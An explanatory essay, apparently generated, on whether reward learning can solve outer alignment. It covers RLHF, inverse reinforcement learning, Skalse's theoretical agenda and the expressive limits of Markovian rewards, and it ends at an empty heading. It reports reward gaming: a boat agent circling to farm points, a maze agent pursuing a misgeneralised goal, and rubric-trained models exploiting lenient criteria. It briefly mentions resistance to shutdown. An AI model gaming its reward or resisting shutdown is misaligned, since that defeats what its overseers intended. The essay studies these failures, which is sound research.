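# Whether reward learning can solve outer alignment, and what a theory of reward learning would have to prove

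## Outer alignment and the learning of reward functions from people

Outer alignment is the problem of specifying an objective that captures what people want from an AI system. The problem arises because developers do not write most of a modern system's behaviour by hand. They choose an objective, usually a number to be increased, and training finds behaviour that scores well. When the objective differs from what people want, a system can score very well while doing something nobody asked for. Reward learning is an attempt to avoid writing the objective by hand by having a program infer it from data about people, such as demonstrations of a task or judgements about which of two results is better. Whether this can solve outer alignment is an open question, though Joar Skalse, who worked on it as a computer scientist at Oxford, argued in 2025 that a mathematical theory could settle it.

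The standard small example of the problem is a boat race. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent (a program that acts in an environment) to play CoastRunners, a video game that awards points for hitting targets along a course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. As Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Training had worked as intended, but the score did not accurately represent the goal.

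Inner alignment is the separate problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew the distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Skalse co-wrote, and illustrated the inner problem with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. The designers' objective was right, but the agent learned a different one. Hubinger and colleagues had a narrower case in mind than the term now often covers, a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. *Outer Alignment*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry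 by markovial, Pace and Dakara, notes that inner and outer failures can occur together and that even experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart. Reward learning bears on the outer problem, and even a flawless reward function would leave the red-door failure possible.

### The decision process

Most of the theory uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its basic object is the Markov decision process, which can describe, for example, a robot that looks after a kitchen. The kitchen has two *states*, dirty and clean, and starts out dirty. The robot has two *actions*, scrub and rest. The *transition function* gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a given next state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and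 the state that follows. The robot receives 10 for turning the kitchen from dirty to clean and loses 1 for every scrub.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | scrub | clean | 0.8 | 9 |
| dirty | scrub | dirty | 0.2 | −1 |
| dirty | rest | dirty | 1 | 0 |
| clean | scrub | clean | 1 | −1 |
| clean | rest | clean | 1 | 0 |

The last ingredient is the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. The *return* of a whole course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

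$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If γ is 0.9 and the robot's first scrub fails, its second succeeds, and it rests from then on, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0 + …, or 7.1. If the first scrub had worked, the return would have been 9.

A *policy* is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Because scrubbing sometimes fails, the return varies, and theorists write a policy's expected return as J. For the policy "scrub when dirty, rest when clean", J = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.9 J), because after a failed scrub the robot faces the same situation again one step later. This gives J ≈ 8.54. A robot that always rests gets 0, and one that always scrubs, even when the kitchen is clean, gets about −0.24, so constant scrubbing is slightly worse than always resting under this reward function. The ranking of all policies by expected return is the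 *policy order*, and a policy that takes only the best available action in every state is an *optimal* policy.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. It characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two assume that the learner knows the entire policy, and the third addresses the more realistic case where the learner has only a finite sample of behaviour. The algorithms have to choose because many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy and later writers call partial identifiability. They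 chose with a heuristic that prefers the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms suboptimal ones.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert, such as a driver, maximises a weighted sum of known features, and showed that a learner can perform close to the expert's level without recovering the expert's weights. This is enough for copying a skill, but much less reassuring for outer alignment, where the reward function is meant for an agent that will act differently from the person, perhaps with greater ability or in new surroundings. Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real ones if the aim is imitation, but must match them as closely as possible if the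 aim is to learn what the demonstrator wants.

Any such inference needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's behaviour arises from their reward function. The simplest of the three standard models assumes that the person always acts optimally. An observer who sees the robot's owner rest even once in a dirty kitchen must then conclude that the owner's reward function is not the one in the table, because resting there is not the best action under that function. People get tired and make mistakes, so this is a strong conclusion to draw from one lapse.

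Boltzmann rationality softens the assumption. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action with some probability, and better actions with higher probability. Write Q\*(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally ever after. The model then gives

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

where β is a positive number that sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Mathematicians call this form a softmax. In the dirty kitchen, Q\* is 8.54 for scrubbing and 7.68 for resting, since resting merely puts the same work off by one step. With β = 1 the person scrubs about 70 percent of the time. With β = 5 they scrub about 99 percent of the time, which is nearly optimal behaviour. A learner that uses this model can draw on more than which action is commonest. The frequencies also carry information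 about how much better one action is than another, provided that the model is true.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step. (Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.) The resulting policy is again a softmax, but over different values. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes slips but values each action as though no slips would follow, whereas the values under maximum causal entropy take later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. An optimal traveller may take the route with changes, but a traveller who knows that they sometimes miss trains has reason to go direct, and the entropy bonus roughly reproduces that caution.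 All three models are simplifications, and Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are of no use when people cannot perform the task. Few could steer a many-jointed robot with a body nothing like a human one, though most could say which of two attempts looked better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a method on that observation, which is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Three processes run side by side:

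1. An agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that a neural network, the *reward model*, currently predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A second algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

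The third step needs a model of how a judgement depends on reward, and the authors took one that Bradley and Terry had published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp r(A)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)}$$

Suppose in clip A the kitchen robot scrubs successfully and then rests, for a total reward of 9, and in clip B its first scrub fails and its second succeeds, for a total of 8. (The formula sums rewards without discounting.) The predicted probability that a judge prefers A is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), about 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's actual answer: 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Over many comparisons, these penalties push the predicted rewards towards values that fit the judgements. The prediction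 depends only on the difference between the totals, as it does with two chess players' Elo ratings, so totals of 109 and 108 would also give 0.73.

This is the softmax of Boltzmann rationality again, applied to two clips instead of a list of actions. Comparisons therefore save the person from having to demonstrate the task, but the learner still needs an assumption about the person. The plain formula makes errors vanishingly rare when one clip is far better, whereas real raters sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71.

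The method spread because of its practical results. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and usually answered within three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours of this work was enough for the agent to learn most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested, with feedback on less than 1 percent of its interactions. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had a ready-made reward function. Collecting comparisons while the agent was learning also helped, because judges then saw the behaviour that exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

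A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the technique into a programme for alignment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve and an agent learn how to achieve it. They argued that a correct reward function would remove a whole class of safety problems, from harmful side effects to resistance to being switched off, because it would penalise any such behaviour. The programme assumes that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they suggested that agents trained in this way could help them evaluate the next agent.

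They justified this ambition with a short existence proof. If any histories of behaviour count as aligned, then aligned behaviour is optimal under a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps exactly when its history so far is one of them. The proof is sound, but it gives no way to find the function from data. The function also depends on the agent's whole history, whereas a reward in a Markov decision process depends on a single step. They wrote that success was not guaranteed, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve.

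### Learned rewards in current training

Developers now use these methods mainly on language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and raters compare whole responses. In recent training runs, a reward model fitted to comparisons is one source of reward among several, though Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still describe RLHF as the dominant approach to aligning such models with human preferences. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers base the reward on the result. For open-ended work, they increasingly write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*. A language model scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic check as a rubric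 with a single criterion.

The mixture varies by developer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using checkers for logic and code, a rubric-based judge for research reports, and, for other tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model trained on preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry-type loss. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes combining fixed rules, learned reward models and language-model judges. The rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic rule can express, while the judges are harder to exploit but noisier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave up the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, and had the language model under training also act as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

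So at least one leading developer no longer needs the large collection of human comparisons, though the reward still comes from a learned judge rather than directly from people. Rubrics also bring back some of the hand-written specification that reward learning was meant to replace, and with it the problem seen in the boat example. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training. A stronger judge did not remove this disagreement when the rubric omitted important ways to fail. The trained model improved mostly on criteria that reward a response for including something.

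## The argument that theory will yield either a method or an explanation of failure

Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) introduces a programme of mathematical research that he says tackles outer alignment "in a fairly direct way". When a reader asked in the comments whether "tackles" meant that the programme would solve the problem or come close to it, Skalse replied that it had the potential to come close. He predicted that if some form of reward learning could solve outer alignment in practice, the research would establish how and prove that the method works. If none could, he expected the research to produce "a precise understanding of why that isn't possible", which would help to guide later work. He thought this the most promising way to solve outer alignment, though not the only one.

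Skalse expected a theory of reward learning to be useful either way, by yielding a method for solving outer alignment or an explanation of why reward learning fails to solve it. This was his opinion, not a theorem, so its strength depends on the questions he proposed and his reasons for thinking they have answers.

### The seven questions

The programme has seven questions. According to Skalse, the answer to the first affects how to approach all the others, and the first four matter mainly because nobody can judge a learning method without answering them.

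1. What is the right language for giving goals to an AI system? The usual choice is a discounted reward function like the one for the kitchen robot. Alternatives include several reward functions at once, rewards that depend on the whole history, and temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Everything that follows compares or learns goals written in this language, so a language that cannot express what people want would undermine all the later answers.
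2. When is it harmless to pursue the wrong goal? Suppose one reward function captures exactly what people want, and the system maximises another. The task is to find conditions on the two functions under which the outcome is still good by the standard of the first, or at least not harmful.
3. How should one measure the distance between two goals? Learned goals will nearly always be somewhat wrong, so a yes-or-no test of harmlessness is not enough. The measure should call two goals close only if confusing them does little damage, which means that it has to build on an account of what damage is.
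4. What happens when a system pursues a goal that is some distance from the right one? The loss might grow smoothly with distance or jump suddenly, and it might depend on how hard the system optimises. None of this has a definite meaning without a measure of distance.
5. Which learning methods are certain to reach a good enough goal, and how much data do they need? Here "good enough" takes its meaning from the measure of distance and from what is known about the cost of error.
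6. How badly does a method do when its assumptions about people are false? This reopens the question of convergence without taking the behavioural model for granted. Skalse calls it crucial, because every method relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology that are likely to be partly wrong.
7. If the error in a learned goal has a known limit, how can a system optimise that goal safely? The limit has to come from results about convergence and false assumptions, and the measure of distance supplies its units.

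The choice of distance measure shows how an early mistake would spread. An obvious measure, the numerical difference between two reward functions at each step, doesn't reliably reflect how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward in the kitchen table by 1,000 changes some numbers by thousands but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Dividing every reward by 1,000 instead produces a function that differs from its own negative by at most 0.018 in any entry, yet the two rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. A learner could therefore come within 0.018 of the true reward by this measure and still have the owner's preferences exactly backwards.

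Progress on safe optimisation could also reduce how accurate reward learning needs to be, because a system that pursues its goal only gently may do little harm even if the goal is quite wrong.

### The premises and the reasons for them

Skalse does not set out his argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To go beyond what people already know how to do, developers will have to give an AI system a reward function, or something very like one, and let the system optimise it in a large, open-ended domain.
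2. For very powerful systems, testing alone cannot establish that this reward function is reliable. That takes a quantitative guarantee which follows from assumptions that people can inspect.
3. Whether a reward-learning method gives a reliable reward function is a mathematical question, and the answer does not depend on which algorithm later optimises the function.
4. The seven questions cover that mathematical question, and researchers can answer them.
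5. Therefore research on the seven questions will either prove that some method works or explain precisely why none can.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons for wanting a theory, while the either-or itself rests on premises 3 and 4.

Skalse supports premise 1 with the example of chess. A program trained to imitate games between strong human players may play slightly better than any of them by combining what different players do best. But Skalse argues that to get a program that invents new strategies and outclasses people entirely, the developer must have it maximise a reward, through search, reinforcement learning or something similar. Supervised learning, imitation and prompting keep a system close to what people can already do, and he expects the same to hold in other domains.

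The chess example is not enough to support the argument, because the rules of chess define winning and nobody has to infer the reward from people. It shows how much a program can gain by optimising a correct reward, but it is no evidence that anyone can obtain one for, say, running a company or caring for a patient.

When Skalse wrote the post, some people told him that language models had made reinforcement learning outdated. He agreed that reward optimisation was not essential to those models, because supervised fine-tuning or prompting could give similar results, but he expected it to become important again once people wanted to do more than automate familiar tasks. That has largely happened. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes reinforcement learning as the standard way to align models with human values and improve their reasoning, and the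 reports from StepFun, Zhipu and DeepSeek all describe using it. Some of the reward comes from automatic checks, which involve no guess about what people want. Skalse's questions about learning apply to the rest, where a reward model or a judge stands in for human opinion.

It is also unclear how often this training takes language models beyond human knowledge in the way the chess example suggests. The same survey reports experiments in which weak or even random rewards significantly improved mathematical reasoning. The researchers attribute this to training having activated ways of reasoning that the model already had, such as working through a problem in code. A random reward contains no information about a better strategy, so at least some of the gains from reinforcement learning do not come from the reward. But these experiments do not show a limit to what longer training with accurate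 rewards can achieve, and premise 1 requires only that such training can sometimes go further than imitation.

Premise 2 is about evidence. As a commenter under the post put it, tests show how a model behaves in a given environment but give no assurance about what it will do elsewhere. Skalse thinks purely empirical methods are inadequate for very powerful systems and wants quantitative guarantees that rest on explicit, auditable assumptions. Learning theory can provide several kinds of guarantee, including proofs that a method converges on the right answer and limits on *regret*, the true reward lost by following one policy instead of a better one. He thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, might eventually provide guarantees too, but was progressing too slowly.

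He had already helped make a broader case for guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposed combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. A learned reward function could form part of such a specification. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, urges extreme scepticism about claims that such proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats, since engineers have known their practical limits for decades. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for both theoretical advances and empirical testing. This seems the better position. The limits of testing are a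 good reason to want theorems, but a theorem about a decision process applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there, and checking that takes observation.

For premise 3, Skalse distinguishes reinforcement learning as a family of algorithms from the problem those algorithms address, which is how to act over time to collect reward. His questions concern the problem, and he points out that it covers essentially any task involving a sequence of decisions. He compares the theory to game theory, which helps explain conflicts between people who have never tried to calculate an equilibrium. Similarly, in his doctoral thesis (2025), which has the same title and roughly the same content as his paper with Abate, he analyses behavioural models instead of individual programs. A result about Boltzmann rationality therefore applies to every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes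 it.

The theory is about which goal to give a system, so it leaves open whether a trained system will pursue that goal. Skalse acknowledges that his agenda does not help with inner alignment, except possibly by suggesting what to look for inside AI systems, and that inner alignment may be the bigger problem. His support for premise 4 is that he had made substantial progress on most of the questions in a fairly short time. He thought one to three years might be enough for something like a mathematical theory of outer alignment.

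### Whether the two outcomes cover every case

The argument correctly assumes that reward learning either can or cannot solve outer alignment in practice, but it doesn't follow that anyone can prove which. A method might work well even though nobody can prove that it does. Proving that no form of reward learning can work would be much harder than finding fault with the known methods, because the proof would also have to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

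Skalse's research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tests the argument on a small scale. In the post, he asks whether the error in an inferred reward function is somehow proportional to the error in the behavioural model. If it is, he writes, the approach may be feasible, and if not, "we should probably give up on IRL". In his thesis, he proved that even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the transition function can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. His proof assumes so little about the behavioural model that the problem is likely to affect new models as well. Yet instead of recommending that people give up on IRL, he advises them in the thesis to use it cautiously and evaluate the learned rewards carefully, and he suggests more robust algorithms and additional sources of data. The theory thus produced a clear negative result without settling whether IRL can work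 in practice.

The question could stay open if a theorem rests on assumptions nobody can check. A proof might show, for example, that some method recovers the true reward of anyone whose choices are Boltzmann-rational. To confirm that a particular person is Boltzmann-rational, a researcher would have to compare the person's choices with their true reward, which nobody can observe. Data can sometimes refute the assumption, and Skalse points to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. But rejecting a bad model does not confirm a better one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's reward function and behavioural model generally cannot both be inferred from their behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that a method must therefore either assume the behavioural model or learn it from data.

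Newer theory has the same dependence on assumptions. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework for proving that a learner will very likely be nearly right, to a system that learns from a limited set of requirements and must also satisfy others it never saw. Any guarantee then depends on assumptions about how the seen and unseen requirements are related. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected to guaranteed-safe AI on similar grounds in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that a proof about a model of the world only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

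The best reply is that a guarantee can hold even if some of its assumptions are false. A theory could guarantee a good enough reward function as long as the error in its model of the person stays below a stated limit. If that limit is high, the assumption is far easier to defend than a claim that the model is exactly right. Explicit assumptions also give critics something specific to challenge. The strength of this reply depends on how much error the guarantees allow. For the standard models, the results on the discount factor and the transition function suggest that some of the limits are close to zero.

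A proof of impossibility can be just as inconclusive if it concerns only the worst case. The definition of robustness in Skalse's thesis requires a method to succeed for every reward function, so a single strange counterexample disqualifies a method. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a person who differs very slightly from the assumed model can still mislead the learner badly. However, their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observes, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an assumption that excludes such constructions, they proved that the average error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

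Reward learning can also fail in ordinary cases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared a learner that knew which kind each person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they do not see a better one further ahead. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward cannot be worth much less than the other.

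There is a parallel in computer science, where some researchers argued that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent system, because it could run any program and no procedure can establish the safety of arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers that a program which prints one sentence and then stops is predictable. An impossibility result about all programs does not rule out proofs about particular ones. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concludes that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. For reward learning, the equivalent would be to choose the data and the task so that the known counterexamples cannot arise.

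Theorists can also prove results about likely cases, and Skalse sketches how in his thesis. Choose a set of likely reward functions, written $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, so that the true reward $R^\star$ belongs to it with high probability:

$$P(R^\star \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The set of reward functions might contain only simple ones, or only ones that give reward in a few situations. Suppose that, for functions in this set, the mistake in the behavioural model can cause only a small error in the reward, and that the learner picks a function from the set whenever one fits the data. Then the learned reward is close to the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ.

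He also describes an environment in which such a restriction makes an otherwise serious mistake harmless. Every run effectively ends after two steps, and the only reward comes at the end and depends on where the first action led. A learner with the wrong discount factor misjudges the strength of all the person's preferences by the same proportion, but still gets their order right. Skalse calls this example rather contrived. A more natural restriction, which requires all reward functions to have the same overall size, does not protect inference against tiny disturbances in the observed behaviour. He regards his results in this area as somewhat preliminary. Someone would also have to justify the choice of likely reward functions, which is another assumption about what people want.

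Whether a method counts as adequate can also depend on the standard of closeness. Skalse finds that if people are Boltzmann-rational, their behaviour leaves little doubt about how they rank policies in the environment where the learner observed them. But the same behaviour can leave too much doubt to guarantee good results under a different transition function or discount factor. The same method and data could therefore be adequate for a robot that stays in one kitchen but not for one that moves to another house.

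Skalse partly answers this. He measures the difference between two reward functions with the STARC distance, which is small exactly when worst-case regret is small. He proves that any other measure that bounds worst-case regret from both above and below must agree with it up to constant factors, so anyone who wants that guarantee in a given environment has little freedom in choosing the measure. But worst-case regret is a demanding standard, as he acknowledges, and someone content with a weaker guarantee could use a more lenient measure. Developers can't choose the standard by mathematics alone, because the choice depends on what the system is for and how much loss people will accept. Once they have chosen, they can use a theorem to determine whether a method is good enough for that use. This is narrower than a verdict on reward learning as a whole, but more useful to someone deciding whether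 to deploy the robot.

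## Whether a reward function can express what people want

Reward learning assumes that there is a reward function to learn. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated this assumption in its most general form as the *reward hypothesis*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines a wording in which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Theorists usually discount that sum. They call the reward function *scalar* because it outputs one number, and *Markovian* because that number depends only on the latest step. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained has this form. If some of what people want does not fit it, no amount of data will make the learned function right.

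Whether a reward function can express a goal depends on what we require of it. The weakest requirement is that the policy people want is the best one under that reward function. For any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, a reward function that gives 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise meets this requirement. But anyone who can write that function already knows what the agent should do in every state and doesn't need reward learning. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, and the reward function must also correctly compare the imperfect policies that training does find.

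### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves out

The usual defence of the reward hypothesis is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
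- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a preference between two lotteries survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

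One can apply the theorem to an agent that acts over time by treating each whole course of events, or *history*, as an outcome. The theorem gives a utility for every history, but it does not divide that utility into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can still divide it by defining each step's reward as the amount the step adds to the utility of the history so far. That amount may depend on everything that has already happened, so the resulting reward is not Markovian. Leike and colleagues used the same kind of function in their existence proof.

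The theorem's other assumptions also fit reinforcement learning badly. According to Skalse and Abate, decision theorists commonly assume a finite set of outcomes, but an agent may face infinitely many histories. They assume preferences over every lottery, but an agent can bring about only those that some policy produces in its environment. And they let a utility function assign any numbers to the outcomes, but many assignments of numbers to histories do not come from any reward function. Skalse therefore warns in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that the theorem does not show that Markovian rewards can express every reasonable preference.

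Bowling and colleagues identified what is missing, which is a fifth axiom. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t placed in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires each step t to have a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

An earlier step may weaken the person's preferences about what follows, all in the same proportion, but it may not reverse them. Preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when there is a reward function r for which

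$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history h. Applied over and over, this equation gives a discounted sum of step-by-step rewards, except that the discount may differ from one step to another. The constant discount factor of the standard theory is a further restriction.

Ordinary preferences can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the kitchen robot also cooks, and its owner likes variety. The owner prefers meat for dinner after eating fish for lunch, but prefers fish after eating meat, so their preference about dinner depends on what they had for lunch.

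### A set of acceptable policies that no reward function picks out

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with this pattern. It has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. For the robot, the states are lunch and dinner, and the actions are fish and meat. The owner will accept the two dishes in either order, but not the same dish twice.

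D(fish) and D(meat) are the rewards for fish and meat at dinner. The menus fish–meat and fish–fish have the same lunch, so fish–meat gets a higher return only if D(meat) is greater than D(fish). The menus meat–fish and meat–meat also share a lunch, so meat–fish gets a higher return only if D(fish) is greater than D(meat). These conditions contradict each other. Changing the discount factor does not help, because it scales both dinner rewards equally.

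A learner that assumes a reward function of this form would go wrong even with plenty of data. Suppose the owner compares whole days and always prefers a varied day to a repetitive one, and each of the four possible comparisons comes up equally often. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula gives fish and meat equal rewards at each meal, so it predicts a 50 percent chance that the owner will prefer the varied day in any comparison. An agent that maximises this reward has no reason to vary the menu, even though the owner chose variety every time.

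The remedy is to change the states. If the state at dinner includes what the robot served at lunch, the reward function can favour meat in one case and fish in the other. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later resolved the counterexample in this way. The limitation therefore comes from combining a reward function with a particular choice of states, and a designer can often avoid it by adding memory to the state. But keeping track of the last seven meals requires 128 versions of each state, and somebody has to know in advance which past events the owner cares about.

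To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. For each set, they checked whether some reward function made all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets failed, and failures were more common when a set's policies differed more from one another. More sets passed when the acceptable policies only had to be close to optimal and better than the rest, though the varied menu still fails. Random sets of policies may not resemble anything people want, so these proportions are a poor guide to real goals. The checking procedure is more useful because, for a known environment, it quickly finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

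### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of goal that matter in practice, starting with goals that combine several rewards. Suppose the robot works for two residents and at each step helps one of them, giving that resident a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9, the residents' returns are 10 and 0 when the robot always helps the first, and 0 and 10 when it always helps the second. If it tosses a coin at each step, each resident can expect 5. Someone who judges a policy by the return of the worse-off resident will rank the coin toss first. No single reward function can rank it above both of the other policies. If a reward function gives w₁ for helping the first resident and w₂ for helping the second, the coin toss scores 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is halfway between the other policies' scores of 10w₁ and 10w₂ and so cannot exceed both.

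This is an instance of a general theorem. If a single reward function reproduces a ranking that depends only on several separate returns, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards reproduces it too. The proof starts from how often a policy can be expected to take each possible step, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return under any reward function is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that step, so every return is a linear function of the same frequencies. Skalse and Abate show that the available policies are varied enough that, if the return under the single reward function stays the same whenever all the separate returns do, it must be a weighted sum of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining individuals' utilities into a group's utility.

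The theorem shows that, except in trivial cases, a reward function cannot express the goals of giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising the worst result, or being as useful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that these goals are irrational. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit of this kind violates the axioms of independence and continuity, since mixing an unacceptable option with a safe one can bring expected harm within the limit and reverse a preference. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether to give up the goals or the axioms. The axioms do not seem compelling enough to settle the question, because a person who tosses a coin to be fair to two residents, or a regulator who sets a ceiling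 on expected deaths, is not obviously irrational.

The second kind of goal involves risk. Many people would take a guaranteed reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the reward grows, such as the square root. The guaranteed reward then has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of half of √11, or about 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second reward function can have a return that is always the square root of the first one's. Under that condition, if two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of steps the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, which rules out the square root.

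The reason is again that a Markovian reward ignores the past. Without discounting, a step worth 1 raises the square root of the total from 0 to 1 if the agent has collected nothing, but only from 3 to about 3.16 if it has already collected 9. The reward function has to assign the same number to that step in both cases. Environments in which each state can be reached by only one route are an exception, because the state then determines how much the agent has collected. A reward function that relies on this would be wrong in other environments.

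The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. A robot can obey this without ever going back, but it disobeys if it walks through a door that locks behind it. A designer who knows the building could list every room with no way back and penalise the robot for entering one, but the list would be wrong if someone changed the locks. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward function can match a modal task in each environment separately, but that none matches it in all environments unless the task does not depend on what is possible. This is a difficulty for reward learning because people often want to use the learned function in a different environment from the one where they provided the data.

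Algorithms already exist for pursuing some goals of each kind. The difficulty is in learning these goals, because most reward-learning methods fit a scalar, Markovian function to the data whether or not the person's goal has that form.

### Other languages for goals

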